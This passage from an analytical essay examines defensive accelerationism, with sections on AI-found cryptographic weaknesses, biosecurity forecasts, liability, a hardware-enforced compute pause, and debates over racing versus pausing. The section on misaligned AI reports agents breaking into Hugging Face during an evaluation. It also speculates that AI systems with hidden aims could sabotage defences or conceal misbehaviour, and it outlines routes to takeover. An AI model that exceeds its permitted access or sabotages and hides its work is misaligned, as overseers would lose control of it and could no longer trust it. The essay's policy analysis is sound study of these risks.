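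Five months later, the weaknesses were in everyday encryption. Encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them, so cryptographers had already prepared post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. On 2 December 2026, three American security bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of classified and military networks to move to the new standards faster and to remove several unapproved methods, some of them widely used on websites.

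British and Australian agencies joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed it in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Other experts urged calm, saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

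In a joint statement published on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

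The episode is mostly encouraging for d/acc. As far as anyone has disclosed, people who wanted to fix the weaknesses found them first, and replacements were ready. But the replacements were ready because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, not AI, and few other fields have replacement defences prepared.

AI is already being used to test the replacements too. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported on 30 November that unreleased Claude models had slightly weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, with no practical risk to today's data. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, remains confident in the standards, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they reported to the government do not affect them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) concludes that readiness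 now means being able to swap algorithms quickly, rather than trusting any single one. That also applies to the zero-knowledge proofs Buterin favours, which depend on problems being hard to solve too.

Replacing encryption everywhere will take far longer than finding the weaknesses did. An eavesdropper who has stored old messages can also decrypt them once a method exists, so new encryption protects only what people send after adopting it. Power stations and water companies are likely to be among the last to change. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, describes defenders waiting for procurement cycles and approvals in risk-averse organisations while attackers use AI against them. Many also lack staff who understand AI. These delays put them in the right-hand column of the table of flaws, where better AI on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

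### Biology

Critics of d/acc are most doubtful about biology. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) are pessimistic about defensive acceleration as a remedy for a world with little regulation, in which anyone can obtain powerful AI models. To them, biological weapons look much easier to make than to defend against. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI worldwide.

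Clancy cites a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, which argues that the main obstacle to making biological weapons has been the difficulty of the research, whereas for nuclear terrorism it was getting the materials. AI can supply knowledge but not uranium. If it can also teach laboratory skills, x in Clancy's model could be higher in biology than almost anywhere else.

Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The trial is good evidence that written advice alone did not turn beginners into competent virologists in 2025. But it provides little evidence about people who already have some training, and models have improved a great deal since. By September 2026, Anthropic was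 treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's risk threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons.

Past predictions of attacks have tended to be too high. Clancy adds up specialists' forecasts, made for a 2014 project, of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The lowest estimates imply 1.23 attacks, the middle ones 2.75 and the highest 5.4, but there was apparently only one. The sample is tiny, and it comes from a period before AI could help anyone carry out an attack.

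Forecasts for the coming decades vary widely. Clancy uses a tournament in which 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated the risks of human extinction. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly chance of 1 in 625,000 that an engineered pandemic ends civilisation once the technology arrives, while the specialists' answers imply 1 in 4,375. In Clancy's more realistic model of health, pausing science for a year is justified under the superforecasters' estimate only if humanity's long-term future is worth more than about 19,000 years of the present world's wellbeing. Under the specialists' estimate, the threshold falls to 95 years.

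Clancy gives the superforecasters a 3 in 4 chance of being right. One reason is that participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower risk estimates themselves. Another is that the third of participants most worried about AI also gave far higher odds of a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike killing a tenth of humanity (0.14% by 2100, against 0.01% for the least worried third). AI can hardly affect asteroids, so this looks like general pessimism. That is a fair criticism of some people who fear AI, but it shows only that their estimates may be too high, not by how much. Clancy still wants society to treat reducing the risk as a goal in its own right.

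Both groups expect defence to catch up eventually. The specialists' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity will rise to 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 and then fall to 0.13% by 2100. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a fall only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Clancy finds some support for this in the research response to past crises. Funding for the American institute that studies infectious disease grew sharply in response to AIDS, and in 2020 about one in every 20 to 25 new scientific papers dealt with Covid. But those responses came after people had started dying, so Clancy's case for moving quickly through the dangerous period relies on surviving the first attack and learning from it.

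Trials and manufacturing took up nearly all of the time needed to deliver the first Covid vaccines. Researchers designed the first mRNA vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but the first authorised doses did not arrive until December. AI that designs vaccines faster would shorten a step that already took only days, so Buterin's target of protection within a month depends on speeding up trials and manufacturing.

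Formal preparation was not much use either. Clancy describes a study by Omberg and Tabarrok (2022) that tested whether a 2019 expert index of countries' readiness for epidemics predicted how they fared against Covid. Almost none of the index's measures did. Countries had fewer excess deaths where people trusted one another and where governments were good at carrying out policies, though neither result was robust. If the pattern is real, it favours Buterin's voluntary protocol over stockpiles and plans, but it also means the protocol would fail in countries where people don't trust each other.

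Air filters avoid most of these problems. They remove particles without anyone having to identify the virus, and owners can install them years before an outbreak, so they depend less than vaccines on outpacing AI. Barnett and Scher are right that a small group could release a virus far more cheaply than a country could fit filters in all its buildings. But the same filters would also work against every later airborne virus, so the cost of defending against each attack would fall over time. Filters can't stop a disease that spreads by another route.

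### One undefended field

A world with secure computers and clean air could still be destroyed through a field that nobody had protected. Buterin has replied that strong defence in other fields can compensate for one where attackers have the advantage. Cannons made castles useless, but he thinks it is unclear whether warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

The example works for warfare because armies use many weapons at once and a country can lose its castles without losing the war. An engineered pandemic is different because excellent cyber defence would not protect people from the disease. Suppose three fields each carry a 0.1% yearly chance of ending civilisation and a fourth carries a 2% chance, for a total of about 2.3%. Perfect defence in the first three would reduce the total only to 2%, but halving the risk in the fourth would reduce it to 1.3%. A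 movement whose members each build whatever they know best could easily spend most of its effort on the three smaller risks.

Progress in one field can sometimes help defence in another, which gives Buterin a partial answer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that AI forecasting might reduce the danger from biological weapons, even without medical advances, by predicting when and how attackers will strike. But predicting what a small group will do probably requires surveillance, and Buterin rejects the kind that Bostrom wanted.

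### Tools that serve both sides

In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought any attempt to do so would fail within about a decade. Clancy replies that if transformative AI is near, even several years of separation could be quite valuable. This is a modest defence of d/acc, but it gives up the idea that a protective technology will stay protective.

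Buterin accepts part of the objection. Ukraine has hardly any navy but has destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, which looks like an ideal case of cheap defence. But he is wary of military technology because people who start building it for one war cannot know where others will use it a few years later.

AI that finds flaws in software is equally useful for repairing a program and for breaking into it. For such tools, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats the key issue as whether people can put the defensive uses in place before the harmful ones spread. Differential access is meant to ensure they can, and it requires someone to decide who counts as a defender. Buterin founded d/acc partly to avoid giving small groups that kind of power.

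The encryption discoveries show the difficulty, though he had nothing like them in mind. Two companies and a government decided who would know about the weaknesses and when, and publishing the methods would have helped every criminal and hostile state. Open-source projects often keep a flaw private for a few weeks while they prepare a fix. But replacing much of the world's encryption takes years, and it's hard to see how a project open to everyone could keep such a secret for that long. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks AI will keep breaking things that nobody had listed in advance, and that some consequences could be terrifying if American companies with closed models lacked a large lead. For dangerous discoveries, at least, the decentralized part of d/acc conflicts with the defensive part. Buterin's general answer, to build systems that are secure from the start, would mean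 fewer such secrets but would not help with those that already exist.

### When the attacker is the AI

So far the attacker has been assumed to be a person with limited means. A misaligned superintelligence would be more capable than any organisation defending against it, so the wait that protects defenders in Clancy's account would work against them. Such an AI would not first need to persuade a terrorist to act for it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Barnett and Scher therefore rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in a lightly regulated world, whatever happens to the risk of human misuse.

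Bitcoinist quotes Buterin as saying that an AI could take over by hacking computers, creating a plague or making people distrust one another. Each of these threats corresponds to one of his fields of defence. To protect computers, he relies on methods such as formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that a program does what its specification says. The proof covers every possible input, so no attacker, however clever, can find one that makes the program violate its specification. An attacker can still exploit whatever the specification left out, including the people who use the system.

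His main defence of this position is *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which developers create superhuman AI by 2027, and it leads by 2030 to either near-utopia or the end of humanity. Buterin objects that people in such a world would have powerful protective technology too. He finds it implausible that they would lack, for instance, a wearable device that prints and injects treatments against any infection or poison as it strikes.

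He has a point, because a scenario that gives the attacker miraculous technology should not limit everyone else to the medicine of 2025. Critics of the essay replied that AI systems would be making the protective devices in this scenario. If the most capable systems all shared the same hidden aims, they could fail to produce a crucial defence or produce a poor one. Having many AI companies might not prevent this, since they train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

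This objection is strong against the injecting device but weaker against simpler defences. Anyone with a particle counter can test an air filter, whoever designed it. A short program that people understand can check a formal proof, even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. A machine that prints new drugs inside the body is harder to check. So d/acc probably offers the most protection against a misaligned AI where its defences are simple and easy to inspect, and less where they are as advanced as the AI itself. Making safe AI has a similar problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that automated research may speed up safety less than capabilities, because safety is harder to measure and an AI could hide its misbehaviour.

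Whether defence can keep up depends heavily on how suddenly AI improves. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose two systems each improve at a rate proportional to the square of their current ability, and one starts 10% ahead. When the weaker system reaches 5 times its starting ability, the leader is 1.8 times as capable as its rival. At 10 times, the leader is 11 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a single leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by a hundred, which could let whoever made it find every other improvement first.

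If AI improves steadily, defenders keep pace, and each filter or verified program makes a takeover harder. A sudden leap would leave no time to install more defences, so protection would depend on what people had already built or on delaying the leap, for example by cutting the computing power available for AI.

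## What defensive accelerationism proposes if time is short

Safety advocates told Buterin that building protective technology faster might be enough if strong AI were half a century away. But they thought AI would probably match humans in about three years and reach superintelligence three years after that. Clean indoor air, secure software and rapid vaccines would not become common that quickly, so somebody would also have to slow the dangerous work, with rules that upset powerful people.

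Buterin found this the most persuasive criticism of his essay. He responds in *d/acc* by asking which regulation he would support in the "least convenient world", where AI is very dangerous and superintelligence may be five years away. He would start with legal liability. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its AI computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

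### Two problems with ordinary regulation

The main proposal for regulating AI in 2024 was a Californian bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety tests from developers who spent more than $100 million training a model or $10 million adapting one, and made them liable if they failed to take enough care. Many critics called it a threat to open source. Buterin disagreed, because so few models cost that much, but he thought the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of its time. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a model of leading quality for $6 million, far below the bill's threshold, and with newer models, spending was shifting from training to use.

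He also worries about militaries, which he thinks are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence. Governments tend to exempt their own forces, and the companies close to them, from safety rules. He therefore wants rules that don't depend on one technical measure and that leave little room for exemptions. Liability can still work after the technology changes, but he admits that it doesn't constrain a military that is in practice above the law.

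### Who would pay for the damage

Buterin considers four groups that victims might sue: users, deployers (companies that offer AI as a service), developers, and the owners of equipment that an AI takes over.

Buterin likes user liability best, because the user decides what an AI does. Customers who might have to pay for an AI's actions would want one that keeps responding to their instructions, which would give developers a reason to build it. He calls such tools "mecha suits for the human mind", after the piloted robots of Japanese comics, and prefers them to self-sustaining AI systems. He also thinks that developers who fear lawsuits may spy on their customers, close their models to outsiders or refuse to serve whole regions.

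Many users could never pay for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer is large enough to sue. But he accepts that somebody with money must have a reason to take care, so he would consider holding deployers and developers liable too. This works badly for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, but he thinks the gap is tolerable because the strongest models will probably be closed. His general principle is a kind of tax on control, under which people could freely build things they don't control, but anyone who keeps control of what they build would have to use part of that control, 20% in his example, for public purposes.

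Buterin's most original idea is that if an AI broke into a company's servers or a laboratory's machines on its way to causing a catastrophe, the company or laboratory would be liable. Nielsen had complained that protective technology pays badly because its benefits go to strangers. This rule would give owners a reason to buy protection by charging them for the danger their weak security creates for others. It would also burden a hospital that runs on ten-year-old computers. Buterin warns against imposing liability everywhere, because the fear of lawsuits keeps small inventors out.

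Liability can cost a developer no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is 1% of its value, or $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. After human extinction, nobody could sue. Liability is therefore a small concession to ask of optimists, and libertarian-leaning economists often favour it. It would burden start-ups and open-source developers most. Its main value to safety advocates is that it would get the world's computers and laboratories secured.

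### The weekly signature

Buterin's stronger proposal is a soft pause enforced through hardware. Manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI equipment but not into consumer devices. To keep running, the equipment would need digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine in the world, so no body could keep its allies' equipment running while shutting down everyone else's. If any one body refused to sign, all the equipment would stop.

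He uses the signatures to deal with military exemptions. Lawmakers can write exceptions into a shutdown order, but the signatures make it very hard to keep one machine running without all the others. Inspectors could check equipment at random. He expects the nuisance of connecting every week to create strong pressure against extending the scheme to laptops.

An optimist might say that three bodies with such a switch look like the small group with "extreme and opaque power" that Buterin warned about in 2023. They would have less power than that, because they could not choose who gets to build AI, but any one of them could threaten to halt a worldwide industry to get something it wanted. The machines could also stop by accident, about three times every two years if each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a hundred. If two signatures were enough, that would happen about once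 in 65 years, but two bodies on good terms with each other could then keep AI running over the third's objections.

### How much time a cut would buy

Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every nine months. A cut that leaves a share r of the stock then takes the world back by

9 × log₂(1/r) months.

A 90% cut leaves a tenth of the stock, which undoes about 3.32 doublings (log₂ 10). If the stock doubles about every nine months, that returns it to its level of 30 months earlier. A 99% cut takes it back 60 months.

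A 90% cut would set research back by much less than 30 months, because researchers would keep their trained models and newer methods, which get more out of each chip. If better methods triple what each chip can do every year, effective computing power, which counts both chips and methods, grows about 7.6-fold a year. A 90% cut would then set it back by only 14 months.

The cut would also be temporary. The machines would start again when the signatures resumed, along with any built in the meantime, so a one-year cut could hardly delay AI by more than a year. The delay would be shorter if some research continued on the remaining machines. The last column of the table assumes that research speed varies with the square root of computing power, which is only a guess.

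| Cut | Stock of computing power goes back | Effective computing power goes back | Research delay from a one-year cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 99% | 60 months | 27 months | 11 months |

For the largest models, the delay might be closer to the full year, because the machines still running would mostly be consumer devices scattered around the world, which are hard to combine into one big training run.

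Buterin argues that even a year or two of delay would help a great deal, because a year in "wartime mode" can achieve as much as a century of complacent work. The first Covid vaccines, which took less than a year to develop, give this some support. But a switch without exceptions would also take machines away from defenders, because people who use AI to design drugs or search software for flaws often depend on the same industrial chips.

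The world would also have to start early, because chips already in data centres do not contain the device. At this doubling time, if manufacturers began fitting it to every new industrial chip today, the old chips would still make up a tenth of the stock after 30 months and a hundredth after 60. Unless their owners retired them sooner, a 90% cut would be impossible for two and a half years and a 99% cut for five, which is all the time available in Buterin's inconvenient world. Registering old chips and verifying their location, which he mentions as existing proposals, would make these cuts possible sooner.

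Buterin's pause would need governments to agree, above all those of the United States and China. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the main criticisms of a different plan for a negotiated slowdown, including that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Buterin's pause would be shorter than those in most such plans, but the same doubt applies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States race to a decisive advantage and then more or less force China to limit its computers. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of central control, and he would rather limit everyone equally.

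He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. People would need to have his four kinds of defence in place by then.

Optimists object to the pause more than to liability. By the earlier rough calculation, a two-year delay could lead to the deaths of up to 1.5% of the people alive. Buterin argues that a switch does developers little harm if it is never used. Safety advocates may find the pause too short, and somebody would have to recognise the critical moment, which could be difficult if an AI were hiding its aims. The rule that any one body can stop the machines helps with this, because only one signer needs to be worried.

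### Alexander's case for Plan C

The soft pause depends on governments. In the autumn of 2026 the debate turned to what companies and their employees should do if governments fail to act. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, groups the strategies into two, adapting a scheme from the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*. Plan A is to work for a global pause, preferably lasting decades. People would use the time to learn how to align AI, make humans more intelligent, or strengthen the pause so that it could last indefinitely. Alexander thinks this offers the best chance of survival.

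Plan C is for a world in which no global pause arrives in time. If the leading companies take misalignment seriously, they agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless rival lasts. They "burn the lead" on safety research, and just before the rival would overtake them, they release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. They wait until the last moment so that they can do the research with AI systems that are nearly superintelligent. Alexander calls the plan dangerous, with many subtle points to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

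He recalls that until about 2023 most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for something like Plan C. After ChatGPT drew public attention to the subject, people in AI safety put more effort into a pause. He thinks they were right to do so, but that "the pendulum has swung too far". He says newcomers have either never heard of Plan C or think it is an accelerationist trick.

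He calls the position he opposes SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He defines its supporters as people who believe that safety-minded companies must stop even if the race will go on without them, that their employees should resign even from safety teams, and that a safety-minded country should restrict AI even if others keep racing. He objects that they have no plan for what happens next. A global pause needs an informed public, informed politicians and technology to verify a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies with good safety teams in front, but SURA would remove those companies and teams from the race.

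His argument is easier to judge with numbers. Let p be the chance of a global pause, a the chance that humanity survives if there is one, and c the chance that it survives without one. The overall chance is

p × a + (1 − p) × c.

Suppose p is 20%, a is 80% and c is 40%. The total is 48%, and two-thirds of it comes from worlds without a pause. If a campaign only for a pause reduced c to 30%, it would have to raise p to 36% to break even. But suppose c is only 5%, because hurried safety research almost never works. The total is then 20%, and even a campaign that reduced c to zero would break even by raising p to 25%. People who share Alexander's wish for a pause can therefore reject his conclusion if they have less faith in last-minute alignment.

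Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts what he considers Alexander's strongest point, that a pause will probably not happen and that many of the good outcomes would come through Plan C. But he doubts that resignations would damage Plan C. He is unsure whether they would help or hurt it, and expects moderate versions of SURA to help both plans on balance. If so, c does not fall and the trade-off disappears. He also thinks people need "a damn good reason" to keep building something that might kill everyone. He thinks the two positions differ less in practice than they seem to, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause.

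*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a temporary pause in which one company halts its work on stronger AI, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if its example doesn't persuade others. This answers the charge that nobody has planned for the race continuing, though the company would still lose some of its lead while it waited. Irving's pause and Plan C both use a lead for safety, but Irving's company uses it now, when the example might persuade others, while Alexander's companies save it for when the research is most useful.

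There may not be much of a lead to use. Alexander's examples assume leads of two and six months. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) believes that Anthropic is in effect following a similar plan and will end up with a lead of less than a month. CA23 also thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, which is a benefit of staying in the race even without winning it.

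Plan C also attracts people who are much less afraid than Alexander. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the start-up Mechanize, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. Decker argues that companies can afford expensive monitoring and delays only if they have a lead and some market power. On that reasoning, an optimist and a worried safety researcher could both work at the leading company. Plan C is a more practical way to unite the two camps than d/acc, because the jobs already exist.

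### Buterin's objection

Buterin dislikes Plan C because of this resemblance between the cautious and the eager. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), published on 28 November with "medium confidence", compares Alexander's essay with a tweet by an American technology entrepreneur. Buterin finds the tweet jingoistic and the essay thoughtful, but thinks the two plans are essentially the same: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, so we should build it first.

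Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own older essays, which hold that a good rule is one that would improve the world if everyone followed it. Alexander once called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin thinks racing fails this test, because any company can believe that it is the responsible one. If several did, he argues in EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), each might see faster work or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat. Small leads could also widen, as he told 80,000 Hours earlier, which gives each company another reason not to come second.

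Alexander, whom Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, replied that he too wants bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepts that the companies might fail to agree. But he doesn't think there is a duty to surrender when bargaining fails. Although he wants countries to take extreme care to avoid war, he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

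Pace answers with a story about Mexico, where drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should then reward the citizens. This comparison is better than Alexander's in one respect, because Ukrainian weapons mainly threaten the invader, while a misaligned superintelligence would threaten everyone, including its makers. It is weaker in another, because the government in Pace's story can arrest both the cartels and the citizens. Alexander is writing about a world where nobody has managed to stop the race, and there it could matter a great deal who finishes first.

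Some of the quarrel comes from different definitions. Buterin's SURA concerns only employees who believe their company is recklessly building something that could end the world. He thinks they should leave and tell the media and governments why. Alexander also attacks the idea that a whole country should stop alone, which Buterin does not defend. According to EconoTimes, Buterin lists public resignation as one option, and purely beneficial work or a dignified exit from the field as gentler ones.

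### Large and small coalitions

Buterin blames the appeal of Plan C on what he sees as a shift among AI intellectuals in the San Francisco Bay Area from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he contrasts an older ideal of technology that anyone could use without permission, such as open-source software and internet protocols, with today's debate over which companies, countries or elites should control AI. He adds that plans for sharing AI wealth mostly cover one country's citizens and would leave everyone else without an enforceable claim.

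His fear is reasonable, though companies may not be the main danger. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous author nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Company leaders acting without one account for only about 8 percentage points, because governments can usually stop them. These figures are largely gut estimates, but if they are roughly right, any remedy that gives governments more power needs safeguards against governments as strong as those against companies.

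One of Buterin's alternatives does try to bind governments and companies together. In his "transparent sandbox", several jurisdictions would each physically hold part of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, making it much harder for one organisation to control them all. As with the three signatures, nobody could act alone. The scheme would fail if whoever trained the model secretly kept a full copy, so the countries would have to supervise the training too. It would also take time to negotiate, and supporters of Plan C think there isn't enough.

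He also sympathises with companies in China and elsewhere that publish open-weight models. American critics call some of them "distillation attackers" for training their models on the answers of stronger ones, an insult he finds hard to take seriously. He argues that open weights spread defensive tools and protect countries from depending on a few firms. CryptoSlate reports that he wants stricter rules for large models and more freedom for small ones that run on consumer hardware, the same distinction he makes for the soft pause.

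That line moves as laptops catch up with supercomputers, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Open weights would also undermine Plan C, because each month they cut from the leaders' advantage is a month less for safety research. Buterin might welcome that, but Alexander would see it as losing the last chance of a careful release. Safety advocates who mainly fear engineered viruses also object, because open models give small groups abilities that only large organisations would otherwise have.

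### Monopoly, delay or neither

Buterin's preference for equal limits dates to 2023, when respondents to his nine informal polls chose a delay for everyone over a monopoly on advanced AI. Nielsen noted a bias in the polls, and their results are also not independent because they all drew on much the same audience.

The polls also provide little evidence about Plan C. Respondents could choose a delay that was certain to bind everyone, and Alexander would probably choose it too. The polls did not cover the situation he is writing about, in which no global delay is available and the careful companies are perhaps a few months ahead. Buterin could learn more by asking whether people would rather have a careful company or a careless one finish first, and how likely a global pause would have to be before they would tell the careful one to stop.

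His views on restraint changed far more than his views on power. In 2023 he made vague appeals for restraint, in 2025 he offered a conditional plan for a worldwide switch, and by November 2026 he was defending people who walk out of AI companies. Throughout, he refused to rely on a small group that promises to use its power well.

Each step lost him some supporters in both camps. In 2023 he told optimists at the leading American companies that they could keep building, and in 2026 he told them that leaving might be the right thing to do. Some safety advocates had joined those companies to make them more careful, and he said their plan differs little from a nationalist's. He has more to offer safety advocates who want everyone to stop, and optimists who run open models on their own computers. Both of these groups can oppose a closed race led by a few companies, but they would probably disagree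 as soon as an open-weight model could help someone make a virus.

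## The promise of abundance

Buterin wants to limit what the winner of an AI race could do to everyone else. Other writers would rather make winning less important. In what is called the abundance framing, they argue that AI could create so much wealth that a modest share, obtained safely, would be worth more than a gamble on getting all of it.

### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, made the argument at an effective altruism conference in London. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, where one can gain only what the other loses. He then assumes that the value of resources to someone rises with the logarithm of the amount, so every doubling is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

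If growth is large enough, even a party with a small share of the total can end up richer. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other ends up much poorer than it was. But if the total grows a thousandfold, a party left with a tenth is still far richer than before. Drexler adds that "greed brings risk", because trying to take nearly everything provokes conflict. Each party therefore does best by aiming for a division that the others find reasonably fair. He calls the range of outcomes in which every party gains enormously "Paretotopia", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement.

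The table illustrates this with a numerical example in which two parties each hold half of today's resources. One considers trying to take 90% of the enlarged total instead of half. If the attempt fails, that party keeps only what it has today.

| Growth in total resources | What the other party has left, compared with today | Chance of success needed to make the grab worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.3 times | 41% |
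| 10 times | 2 times | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 200 times | 92% |

If value grows with the logarithm of wealth, 90% of the total is worth 0.59 more than 50% of it (ln 1.8), however large the total is. Growth raises the value of the equal share, which anyone who tried to seize more and failed would lose. Abundance therefore deters people who might fail, but has much less effect on anyone who is sure of succeeding.

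In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an August 2024 article in his newsletter AI Prospects, Drexler adds the condition that the parties must in effect face a single decision about the whole expansion. If resources grew in steps of 50%, a thousandfold increase would take 17 steps, and at each one a grab would look worthwhile with only a 41% chance of success. Rivals who looked far enough ahead would see the steps as one decision, but a government facing an election in two years might not.

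For this reason Drexler wants people to work out agreements before they need them. In 2018 he thought serious politicians could not yet discuss an AI-driven expansion, so he proposed unofficial talks on milder versions of the idea, such as very cheap solar power. He expected that reality would eventually give "a hard shove", and that governments looking for a new policy would then have one ready. He hoped for terms that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept. Politicians now discuss advanced AI seriously, but many, including Senator Cruz, discuss it as a race to win.

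### Who would rather share than race

If AI multiplied everything the world has today by 1,000, a party could accept a tenth of the new total, which would be 100 times today's total. Or it could race, with a 60% chance of taking everything and a 40% chance of ending up with only the equivalent of today's total.

If the party values resources logarithmically, the two options are worth

sharing: ln 100 = 4.6

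racing: 0.6 × ln 1,000 + 0.4 × ln 1 = 4.1

and it shares. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, they are worth

sharing: 100

racing: 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 1 = 600.4

and it races. The first party would need a 67% chance of winning before it raced, and the second would need only 10%.

Whether rivals can strike a bargain also depends on how they value resources. Rivals are often overconfident, so suppose two of them each believe they have a 60% chance of winning. If both value resources logarithmically, about 6% of the total is enough to satisfy each of them. If both value resources proportionally, each wants 60%, so no division can satisfy both.

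A risk of catastrophe does little to change the second party's choice. Suppose a race might also end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, while sharing is safe. A party with proportional values would still race unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 83%. The risk would therefore discourage such a party less than safety advocates might hope.

The abundance framing therefore works on people whose wants can be mostly satisfied, which probably includes most people when it comes to their own homes, health and leisure. It fails with people who want as much as possible, not all of whom are greedy. An altruist who would use every additional planet to support more happy lives could value the thousandth planet as much as the first. An AI whose goal is always better served by more resources would also prefer to race.

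*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists among e/acc's main claims that human wants are infinite and that intelligence and energy use should drive each other upward without limit. Infinite wants are compatible with sharing, because value that is logarithmic in resources also never stops rising. The claim about energy use is incompatible with sharing, because someone who thinks energy use is good in itself has no reason to value the next unit less than the last.

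O'Neill and colleagues, who are economists and environmental researchers, argue that AI is more dangerous in an economy that aims at endless growth. They want to replace optimising with "satisficing", or aiming for enough. If it worked, this would make a race less tempting without any increase in wealth. They also call for caps on resource use, because cheaper production usually leads people to consume more. Few optimists would accept those caps, so the proposal is much less likely than Drexler's to unite the two camps.

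### Amodei's carrot and stick

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes far more often about AI's dangers than about the wealth it could create. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he explains that he focuses on the risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a very good future. He also thinks fear is not enough to motivate people, who need something to fight for. Yet he worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they talk about the technology's benefits.

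He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks it could defeat most diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty within five to ten years of its arrival. He doesn't expect instant transformation, because experiments take time, data can be scarce and people have to agree to change.

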